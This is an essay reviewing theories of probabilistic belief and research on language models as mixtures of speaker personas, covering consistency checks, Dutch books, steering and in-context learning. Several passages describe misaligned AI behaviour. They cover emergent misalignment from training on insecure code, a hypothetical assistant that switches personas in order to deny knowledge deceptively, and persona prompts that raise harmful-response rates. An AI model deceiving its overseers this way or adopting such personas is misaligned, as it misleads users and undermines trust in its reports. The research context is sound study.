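Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory requires a belief to remain probable after the believer learns anything compatible with their beliefs. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) presents Leitgeb's rule as believing the strongest stable claim and everything that follows from it. With equal weights, A is not stable, because its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2 if the detective learns that there was an accomplice. Stability keeps beliefs consistent, but it can rule out belief in very probable claims. In an example by Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin, a doctor gives a patient a 1/2 chance of surviving exactly one month, 1/4 for exactly two months, 1/8 for three, and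 so on. The patient has a more than 99.9% chance of dying within a year. Yet under the stability theory the doctor cannot believe this or any other limit on the patient's survival, because a patient who reaches any given month has an even chance of living beyond it.

Lin and Kelly prefer to compare possibilities with each other and rule one out when another is more than a fixed number of times as probable. Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, object that this can lead to belief in something improbable. In their example, a deck of cards has a 90% chance of being fair and a 10% chance of being 52 aces of spades. If the question is whether the deck is fair and which card will come up, the trick deck has a probability of 10%, while the fair deck's 90% is split among 52 cards, at about 1.7% each. If the required ratio is five, someone would conclude that the deck is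 the trick one, although it is 90% likely to be fair.

Goodman and Salow's own account makes belief relative to a question. The believer ranks the possible answers by probability and rules out an answer if the more probable ones add up to at least the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the first detective believes A when the question is whether there was a key, and B when the question is whether there was an accomplice. When the question is whether both were true, the detective believes that they weren't. When the question is which of the three worlds is real, the detective has no opinion. The account requires consistency within each question but not between different ones. This seems to me the best description of the yes-yes-no pattern, but it is little help to someone running a consistency check, which compares answers to different questions.

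Harman suggested that after accepting a claim, the believer should treat it as known and update the other probabilities. If the detective says yes to A, he rules out world 3, and the probability of B drops to 1/2, too low for a yes. The answers stay consistent, but they depend on the order of the questions, because a detective who starts with B will accept B and not A. Douven argues in *The Sequential Lottery Paradox* that combining this procedure with the rule that high probability justifies belief leads to a further paradox.

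Others deny that probability alone can determine belief. Suppose a bus hit a parked car overnight, and the blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area. Either that statistic alone or the testimony alone of an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time would make it 90% likely that the bus was blue. Lara Buchak argues that only the eyewitness justifies outright belief, much as courts don't convict on statistics alone. A rule that draws this distinction escapes Douven and Williamson's theorem because it isn't purely formal. But a forecaster who reports only probabilities leaves out the information needed to apply it.

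### What the probabilities are about

The burglary weights apply directly to possible facts, whereas Solomonoff's mixture assigns probabilities to sequences of observations. "The next symbol is 1" is a claim about the sequence, so the mixture gives it a probability directly. For "all ravens are black", someone first has to decide which sequences are compatible with the claim, as Leike and Hutter do in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*. They found that seeing a black raven sometimes lowers the mixture's probability that all ravens are black.

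In any Bayesian mixture, seeing a black raven can lower the probability that all ravens are black. Suppose that under one hypothesis ravens are rare and all black, so the next bird has a 1% chance of being a black raven. Under another, ravens are common and a few are white, and the chance is 10%. Seeing a black raven then multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis, and so the odds that some ravens are white, by ten. Leike and Hutter argue that the fault lies with the principle that a black raven must always be evidence that all ravens are black.

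In an internet forum dispute over what counts as a hypothesis, one participant argued that Solomonoff's weights are inconsistent. If two independent hypotheses, X and Y, each have a ten-bit description, each gets a weight of 1/1024, so the probability of "X or Y" should be about 1/512. But writing down "X or Y" takes about 20 bits, which gives it a weight of about one in a million, some 2,000 times too small. The participant's intuition was that extra words can make a claim less probable by making it more specific, or more probable by adding alternatives, but a prior based on length always gives the longer claim less weight.

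Other participants replied that "X or Y" is an event, not a hypothesis in Solomonoff's sense. A hypothesis has to predict the observations completely, down to every pixel if they come from a camera. One program can print the prime numbers and another the square numbers, but no sequence is "the primes or the squares". The probability of "X or Y" is the sum of the weights of the hypotheses under which it is true, 1/1024 + 1/1024 = 1/512, and doesn't depend on the length of the phrase. X and Y are rival accounts of the whole sequence, so the objection's assumption that they are independent is false. "Not X" is the event that some other hypothesis is right, and its probability is 1023/1024.

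A program that picks X or Y at random and then runs it would be a hypothesis, but only as one more entry on the list, not as a replacement for the event "X or Y". This reply removes the inconsistency, and it also explains how to give a probability to a claim C about the world after observations x:

P(C | x) = Σ w(h | x) · c(h),

where c(h) is the probability of C if hypothesis h is right. The mixture supplies the weights w(h | x), but someone has to supply c(h) by interpreting each hypothesis. A program that simulates a universe and then picks out the view from one camera may settle many facts that the camera never records. Another program may produce the same pictures from a different universe, or from a bare table that settles nothing beyond them.

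Suppose a claim C is true under hypotheses with half the weight, false under hypotheses with 30%, and unsettled under the remaining 20%. Reporting 0.5 for C and 0.3 for its negation would be incoherent because they add up to only 0.8. The forecaster could drop the hypotheses that don't settle C and report 0.625 and 0.375, or report a range from 0.5 to 0.7 for C. Dragonevskiy restates a result by Peter Walley that such ranges avoid a sure loss if some coherent set of probabilities falls within all of them.

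The interpretation must also stay the same from one question to the next. If each hypothesis corresponds to a single probability distribution over possible worlds, every claim's probability comes from the same weighted average of those distributions, and the no-Dutch-book theorem applies. The theorem no longer applies if someone interprets a hypothesis as a world with a key when asked about A and as a world without one when asked about "A and B", even though the mixture's probabilities for the observations remain coherent.

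A text predictor's observations are words, so its coherence concerns its probabilities for the next word. Suppose it predicts that one page will give the chance of rain on a certain day as "70%", and that another will give the chance of no rain that day as "40%". In both cases, its probabilities for the next word add up to one, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them. But the stated chances add up to 110%, and researchers have built Dutch books against probabilities that language models state in their answers.

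## How a mixture's answers change with the context

To a text predictor, everything before an answer is data. This context includes the wording of the question, any role that the prompt describes, and the earlier turns of a conversation. If c is the context and a is a possible answer, the mixture's probability for the answer is

ξ(a | c) = Σ w(h | c) · h(a | c), where w(h | c) = w(h) · h(c) / ξ(c).

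A mixture updates on the context c by Bayes' rule, multiplying the weight of each hypothesis h by h(c), the probability that h gave to c. When the same question appears in two different contexts, the hypotheses are the same but their weights differ, so the answers can differ too.

### Evidence about the facts and evidence about the speaker

With human writing, a full hypothesis combines a world hypothesis f, about what the facts are, with a speaker hypothesis s, about who is writing, what they know and what they want. Suppose the two start out independent, so that each pair has weight w(f) · w(s). For a given speaker, some contexts are equally probable whatever the facts are. Then

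w(f, s | c) = w(f) · w(s) · P(c | s) / ξ(c),

and adding up over the speakers gives w(f | c) = w(f). Such a context changes the weights of the speakers but not those of the world hypotheses.

For example, bats can see, although many people think they are blind. Suppose a predictor puts all its weight on world hypotheses in which bats can see, but is uncertain who is writing. It gives weight 0.8 to an informed speaker, who gives the true answer 95% of the time, and weight 0.2 to a mistaken speaker, who gives it 10% of the time. The predictor therefore expects a true answer to "Can bats see?" with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

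Now suppose the writer has just remarked that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, which is another myth. The mistaken speaker makes this remark with probability 0.5 and the informed speaker with probability 0.05. The informed speaker's new weight is

0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.04 / 0.14 ≈ 0.29,

and the probability of a true answer falls to about 34%. The remark has nothing to do with bats, and the predictor is as certain as before that they can see.

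| Context before "Can bats see?" | Weight of informed speaker | Probability of a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 78% |
| One remark like the one about goldfish | 0.29 | 34% |
| Two such remarks | 0.04 | 13% |
| A heading twice as likely from the informed speaker | 0.89 | 86% |

The last row could be a heading such as "A zoologist answers your questions". Such a heading helps only to the extent that it is more common above well-informed texts than above others.

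A plain assertion in the context is evidence about the world when the predictor is unsure of the facts. Suppose the predictor gives a 50% chance that a certain bridge is closed, and the same two speakers are right about bridges as often as they are about bats. If the text then states that the bridge is closed, the chance that it is closed rises to 78%, because that sentence has probability 0.78 if the bridge is closed and 0.22 if it is open. The informed speaker's weight stays at 0.8, because both speakers were equally likely to write that sentence. The facts about bats are already settled for the predictor, so if the text instead states that bats are blind, the predictor's view of bats stays the same. The statement is then evidence about the writer, and the informed speaker's weight drops to 0.18.

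### Two questions with different speakers

"Are bats blind?" asks whether X is false. Suppose this question mostly occurs in texts where the two speakers are equally common, perhaps because people often ask it after hearing the myth. The informed speaker wrongly answers "yes" 5% of the time and the mistaken speaker 90% of the time, so the probability of "yes" is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.475. The probability of "yes" to "Can bats see?" was 0.78, so the two probabilities sum to 1.255.

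These answers fail the negation check but don't violate the laws of probability. The two answers to "Can bats see?" have probabilities 0.78 and 0.22, and the two answers to "Are bats blind?" have probabilities 0.475 and 0.525, so each pair adds up to one. The sum of 1.255 combines 0.78 from the first prompt with 0.475 from the second, and probabilities conditioned on different prompts don't have to add up to one.

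The excess has a simple form. If the informed speaker has weight w₁ after one question and w₂ after the other, and the two speakers answer truly with probabilities p and q, then

P("yes" to X) + P("yes" to not-X) = 1 + (w₁ − w₂) · (p − q).

Here the second term is 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. It is zero if each speaker has the same weight under both prompts, or if the speakers are equally reliable. With these two speakers, a difference in weight of about 0.21 would produce the average sum of 1.18 that Imel and Qi measured in Qwen3-4B. But a bias towards "yes" could have the same effect, so this doesn't show that a change in weights is the cause.

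If a long introduction made it practically certain that the speaker was the mistaken one, the probabilities of "yes" would be 0.10 and 0.90. These add up to one, so the answers would no longer be inconsistent, but both would usually be wrong.

### Language models as mixtures of speakers

Several accounts of language models use this mechanism. In 2021, Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, as inference about hidden concepts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues write this inference as a mixture, with concepts learned in training as the hypotheses.

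Other accounts focus on the writer. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) traces this idea to two works from 2022. The pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of characters, and Jacob Andreas argued that they infer the beliefs and goals of a text's probable author. In 2024, Joshi and colleagues applied the idea to truthfulness. They proposed that training text contains clusters of truthful and untruthful personas, and that a model that infers an untruthful one also gives untruthful answers on other subjects. The goldfish remark works the same way.

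Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argued in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a capable model must predict the rest of the world as well as the author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. The model would probably predict things in less detail the further they are from the writer. In their account, the model infers from a prompt which hidden states of the world would most probably have led to that text. For example, a prompt reporting that someone found buried treasure tomorrow would imply that the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday.

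A prompt can supply an observation, such as a camera image of a diamond in a vault, but not the fact that the diamond is there. The words "New York Times" at the top of a prompt are weaker evidence that the newspaper published an article than the article's appearance on its website. The request "answer truthfully" is also only an observation, and its effect depends on who tends to write the text that follows such a request.

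The most developed recent version is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In this account, a language model first learns to simulate many personas by predicting text. Post-training, the later stage in which developers reward helpful and harmless answers, then refines the model's idea of one character, the Assistant. A version on an internet forum, *the persona selection model*, describes this in terms of probability. The hypotheses are about what the Assistant is like, and each training example is evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted it. The result is still a distribution, so the context can shift it further, and the account doesn't claim that one coherent persona appears in every context.

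This explains some odd results from earlier research. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as a 19th-century writer would have. Models trained to insert security flaws into code produced statements about wanting to harm people, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect mostly disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. A helpful programmer who is asked for a flaw is about as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the example no longer shifts weight between them.

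*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests more directly whether the Assistant inherits traits from earlier training. The models' pretraining data included a written set of principles. The researchers removed every example citing certain principles from the post-training data, yet the finished assistants still cited those principles. This pretraining also reduced misaligned behaviour, but only when the post-training data matched the persona from pretraining.

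A commenter on the forum objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if emergent misalignment had never appeared, supporters could have called that a success too. One of the theory's authors replied that the training examples look deliberate, and that the opposite result would be much harder to explain for the bird names. The commenter partly accepted the point about birds.

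Base rates also matter less when many examples come from the same character. Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious rather than careless start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious programmer is only 1% more likely to produce each example. A thousand examples multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so the odds become 21 to 1 in favour of malice. This assumes that the examples slightly favour malice, which the two sides disagreed about. The commenter's request for predictions made in advance is still reasonable.

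Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating all fine-tuning as a reweighting of hypotheses goes too far. In one experiment, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a pleasant task for heads and a harmful one for tails, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the message with the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and across 50 variants it generally favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. Before post-training, the model gave each side about 50%. A fair coin's result doesn't depend on what the Assistant likes, so post-training had affected a prediction about an event as well as the choice of speaker.

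Some contradictions are also hard to attribute to a change of speaker. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Few human writers do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model failed to combine two expectations, that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. That may be right, but it adds to the theory to explain a result the theory didn't predict.

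They also describe how switching speakers could make an assistant deceptive even if none of its personas lies. Suppose a developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to answer most questions as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, but questions about those Olympics as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Alice never has to lie because Bob, who really doesn't know about those Olympics, answers the questions about them.

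### Prompts and steering as shifts in one belief

Researchers can change a model's behaviour without changing its prompt by using activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's activations while it runs. The vector is often the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Bigelow and colleagues proposed that prompting and steering both change the model's belief in a concept, such as the persona that is answering.

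Their argument starts from the odds form of Bayes' rule. The logarithm of the odds for a persona is its starting value plus the evidence from the prompt. Examples in the prompt add evidence, while steering adds a constant that doesn't depend on the prompt, like a change in the prior. The complete model is

log odds = b + a · m + γ · N^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples in the prompt, m is the strength of the steering, and b, a, γ and α are numbers fitted to the data.

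Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 1/2. Without steering or examples, the persona has a probability of about 2%. This rises to 27% after nine examples, 50% after 16 and 73% after 25. The probability stays low at first and then increases quickly, although the log odds rise smoothly. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the persona reaches 50% after four examples instead of 16.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta. They used five personas that the model would normally avoid, including a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist, with 1,000 questions for each. Each question asked whether the model would say something like a given statement. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, and the researchers varied the steering strength. They fitted the formula using some steering strengths and predicted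 the probabilities of the model's answers at others. The correlation between predictions and results averaged 0.98 for these probabilities and was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona became more probable than not.

This is good evidence that the two methods act on a common quantity, at least for these yes-or-no personas, but weaker evidence that the quantity is a Bayesian posterior. If each example were independent evidence of the same strength, the log odds would grow in proportion to N, but Bigelow and colleagues let them grow more slowly because earlier experiments had shown slower growth. They also equate belief in the persona with the probability of its answer, so they don't measure the belief separately. Any system that adds the two influences and puts the sum through an S-shaped curve would fit equally well, which is why other researchers test directly whether models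 update by Bayes' rule.

The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts, and it does not correctly predict the effect of very strong steering. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. For the models and personas where the formula works, it implies that a few more examples can change most of the answers when the model is near the crossover but have almost no effect when it is far from it.

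### Role-play and belief

A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth. On the speaker account, the prompt has changed who is talking but not the model's view of the solar system. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with 15 personas, ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that people of the time believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected.

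The researchers measured belief in two ways. The first was a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. They scaled its output so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The second was a pair of conversations. In one, they wrote the false claim as the model's own statement, then replied that many experts disagree and asked if it was sure. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

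A prompt describing the character was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, with little change in the probe's scores. The researchers also trained versions of the model in three ways:

| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
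| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections on itself. The last row covers different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the other rows.

The model trained on 300 answers spoke like the character but usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often without dropping the role. It still defended 65% of the claims that were both true and accepted in the character's time, so its concessions can't be explained entirely by the challenge bringing out a more cautious speaker, which would also be a change of context. It defended only 0.5% of the false claims that the character would have rejected. The character's beliefs therefore had some effect, but much less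 than the truth did.

Open Character Training had a larger effect. The model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before training, and it usually defended the old falsehoods. Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model, showed a similar but weaker pattern, defending the falsehoods 17% of the time after ordinary persona training and 42% after character training. Prompts and short training therefore mostly change the model's voice, while longer training can also change which claims it relies on when it reasons.

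Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds. The old falsehoods scored 0.43 after ordinary persona training, but that training had added only 0.05, so they already scored well above ordinary falsehoods before it. The conversations partly make up for this weakness. Claims with high probe scores were defended about 27% of the time when challenged, compared with 7% for low-scoring claims, although the correlation was only 0.21.

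### Whether post-training leaves a single character

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a model before post-training as a mixture over speakers, with weights that depend on the conversation so far. They argue that after post-training, the speaker's personality is largely independent of the context, though the context still affects the speaker's immediate goals. On their account, changes in the weights therefore matter much less for commercial assistants.

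The evidence comes from seven models that continued human conversations, both before and after post-training. Before post-training, the models predicted human text about as well as their own. Afterwards, they predicted their own text very well and human text much less well. This shows that post-training narrows the range of voices a model writes in, but not that the model always expresses the same opinions, because it can contradict itself in a uniform style.

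One commenter on the persona essay described how a fixed character could form. Before post-training, the part of the network that simulates authors takes its instructions from the prompt. Post-training might hard-code those instructions, so that the network always simulates a helpful and honest chatbot, whatever evidence the context contains. It might instead only give this character a very large weight. The character would then look fixed in short conversations, but enough evidence could still displace it. Suppose post-training raises the informed speaker's weight in the bat example from 0.8 to 0.999. One goldfish remark then lowers the chance of a true answer from 95% to 94%, and a second lowers it to 87%, but after four such remarks it is 18%.

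The experiments suggest a large weight. Bigelow and colleagues found that dozens of examples in a prompt were enough to bring out personas in post-trained models that post-training suppresses. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far models move from their usual character in ordinary conversation. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They used the direction from the average role to the default character to measure how much a model resembles its usual Assistant.

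In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted away from it when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI, although nobody had asked them to play a role. Prompts that assigned a role had a stronger effect. When the assigned persona was likely to comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without the persona. Keeping the activations within the Assistant's normal range cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests, which suggests that the drift was part of the cause.

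A Bayesian mixture would combine evidence from the whole conversation, so one new message should usually shift an established character only slightly. However, the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the scale, though only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had just moved. This fits a mixture less well, but it doesn't rule out accumulation, because the latest message partly reflects what came before it, as Lu and colleagues note.

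Some evidence also supports stability. Mahadik and Skapars compared activations for honest and deceptive personas in a small Llama model and found that the default assistant's were close to the honest ones. Treating an assistant as one fairly truthful speaker is therefore probably a good approximation for routine technical questions.

A language model can become much less accurate in some long conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, scripts of conversations as if it had already taken part in them. In one script, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. A conversation about consciousness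 lowered its accuracy on that subject from 86% to 36%.

Lampinen and colleagues also used a probe for true and false answers. On questions about the subject of the conversation, its results reversed, and activations for false answers came to look like those for true ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that role prompts barely changed such scores, because the two studies scored different text. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements placed in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own "yes" or "no", where the activations may also reflect which answer suits the character.

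Another script supports that reading. Two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's output switched depending on which side was speaking. Evidence about the facts would not reverse at every turn. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing roles and had not changed its underlying knowledge. Openly fictional stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have played a part.

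The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so greater size did not prevent these changes. If that pattern holds for other models, scale alone will not keep more capable assistants in one character, because the ability to infer a speaker from context also lets a conversation change the speaker more easily.

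## How closely trained language models behave like coherent mixtures

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its log loss. If the training data come from a mixture of sources, the Bayesian mixture over those sources has the lowest expected loss, so a network that predicts such data well enough has to give nearly the same probabilities. Training does not require the network to keep a list of hypotheses or apply Bayes' rule. Researchers have tested whether networks match the mixture mostly on in-context learning.

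### Networks that average two strategies

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse prompts that contain noisy examples of an unknown function, followed by a new input. The function comes from one of several families, such as straight lines or a certain type of curve, and the prompt doesn't name the family. The predictor with the lowest average squared error is the Bayesian one, which averages the function's value over the posterior. A trained network's error therefore splits exactly into two parts:

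error = gap between the network and the Bayesian predictor + remaining uncertainty about the function.

Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap between the trained model and the ideal predictor shrinks as the training prompts become longer and more numerous. No predictor can avoid the rest of the error, but the uncertainty about which family the function belongs to falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. After a few examples, the ideal predictor does about as well as one that knew the family from the start. The proof covers a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, and it assumes the order of the examples doesn't matter. It also requires test prompts to resemble the training prompts, since the gap can grow in proportion to the difference between them.

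*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies what small transformers learn. In its simplest task, each sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from an urn, and the training data come from a fixed number of urns. A Bayesian predictor could either memorize, giving weight only to the training urns, or generalize, allowing any proportions of colours. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the prompt shows ten red balls in a row. The memorizing predictor gives another red a probability of about 80%, because neither training urn has a higher proportion of red. The generalizing predictor gives 11/12, or about 92%.

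The networks' predictions were close to a weighted average of these two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the weights as a posterior that builds up during training:

log odds of memorizing = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the predictors' code and data with ordinary programs. The last term acts as a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's. A long list of urns takes more bits than a counting rule, so networks can start out generalizing and switch to memorizing once the lower loss outweighs the extra complexity. The switch comes later when there are more urns.

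With only three fitted numbers (α, β and γ), the formula predicted the networks' outputs with an R² of 0.97 on a regression task and a rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns. Wider networks memorized more, and the formula fitted them with a smaller penalty on complexity.

This is the best evidence that a trained network can behave like a mixture, but the formula differs from a full Bayesian mixture in that the weight between the two strategies depends on training and not on the prompt. Ten reds in a row have a probability of 1/11 under the generalizing predictor and about 1/19 under the memorizing one, so Bayes' rule would shift the odds towards generalizing by a factor of about 1.7. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, so their fit doesn't show whether the networks make such shifts.

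They also argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Some researchers had called networks that generalize non-Bayesian because the best prior for the training data includes only the training urns. But generalizing is the right response under a prior that allows every urn. This is fair, but it makes the Bayesian description easier to satisfy, because one can often find a prior that fits the behaviour after seeing it.

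### Forecasts that drift

One test works without knowing the prior. A coherent forecaster can't expect its own forecast to rise or fall on average, because it should already have made any change that it can foresee. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If θₙ is the forecast after n observations, the condition is

E[θₙ₊ₖ | first n observations] = θₙ for every k,

where the average runs over the forecaster's own predictions of what comes next.

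A mixture of a fair coin and a trick coin satisfies the condition that the current forecast equals the expected forecast after the next toss. After three heads, the probability of another head is 19/22. If the fourth toss lands heads, the forecast rises to 35/38, and if it lands tails, the forecast falls to 1/2. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 19/22 × 35/38 + 3/22 × 1/2 = 19/22. For forecasts of the next symbol, the condition applies only when the order of the symbols doesn't matter. If a source repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, the forecast should change at every step.

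Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their motivating example, 50 of 100 patients in a drug trial have reported results, and a company asks a language model to fill in the rest. The invented patients add no information, so the forecast for the next patient should stay the same on average however many the model invents first. In artificial tasks with simple known sources, the models passed when they generated short continuations, but their forecasts drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data at the rate Bayes' rule implies.

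Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. It is safer to conclude from the drift only that a model's distribution over whole sequences is not a mixture of hypotheses under which the patients are interchangeable, even though the trial's design makes them so. Drift doesn't make that distribution incoherent, because a model's next-symbol probabilities always multiply out to a single distribution.

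Those models are now old. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *From Drift to Coherence* that the drift can be temporary in newer models. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, and read the probability of each option directly from the network. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when they seeded the prompt with a few answers from ordinary runs of the model, and when they fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones.

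Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief. Their accuracy figures for Llama make this doubtful:

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once, directly | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

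Without seeds, the repeated answers were far less accurate than a single direct answer. The context included the request for a list of answers and a sample list in which the letters varied. Kim and colleagues report that the models copied only the format of this sample, but people who write such lists vary their answers, so a good predictor of text may do the same.

Removing drift also didn't always improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On CommonsenseQA, the average mismatch fell from 0.107 for direct questions to 0.067 with fine-tuning and five seeds. On AI2-ARC, it rose from 0.125 to 0.194 with fine-tuning and one seed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale condition is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient. As with the negation check, a model can satisfy the condition by giving every option the same probability.

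### Betting against separate answers

The martingale test is done within one context. Consistency checks usually compare answers from separate conversations, where the model's earlier answers aren't in its context, and they often use probabilities that the model writes as numbers.

Paleka and colleagues ran their ten checks this way on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving a claim and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets and 52% on questions made from news articles.

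Some checks predicted accuracy much better than others. One check requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both. On the market questions, failures of this check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy a particular check. The adjusted forecaster was more consistent on that check, but it wasn't reliably more consistent on the others or more accurate.

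Each of those checks covers a few answers at a time. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead searched for the best possible set of bets against all of a model's answers together. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock, scaled to a standard deviation of one, and asked about the next day's return. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divide the returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events. They asked about each event in a separate conversation and collected 365,100 answers across 100 combinations of stock and date.

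In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The last should equal the sum of the other two, 0.7833. Someone who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes a profit of 0.0334/3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does. Andrews and Sarkar scored each model by the largest such profit per unit staked, a measure Andrews had proposed in *Revealed Rationality*.

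The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A pair of opposite claims whose probabilities add up to 1.4 would give a profit of 0.2, so Mistral Small 3.2 was very incoherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216 per forecast. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

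Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. They added a short note from the person asking, such as "I drank coffee this morning" or "My phone battery is at 70%". Most of the notes made the answers more incoherent, in the worst case by about a factor of ten. Adding a company's name or a news headline also increased incoherence, as did instructions to count past returns in each range and then adjust the result by judgement. When they asked about all 14 events in one prompt, incoherence fell almost to zero. These experiments cover one model and one kind of forecast, so the effects may differ for others.

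Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared separate and shared conversations more directly, using questions about future events in politics, technology and other areas. They tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each: the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When the models answered in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they answered within one dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode, also improved markedly.

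Thirty scenarios are too few for precise comparisons between models, but the difference between the two settings is large and agrees with Andrews and Sarkar's result for the 14 events.

### Updating on evidence

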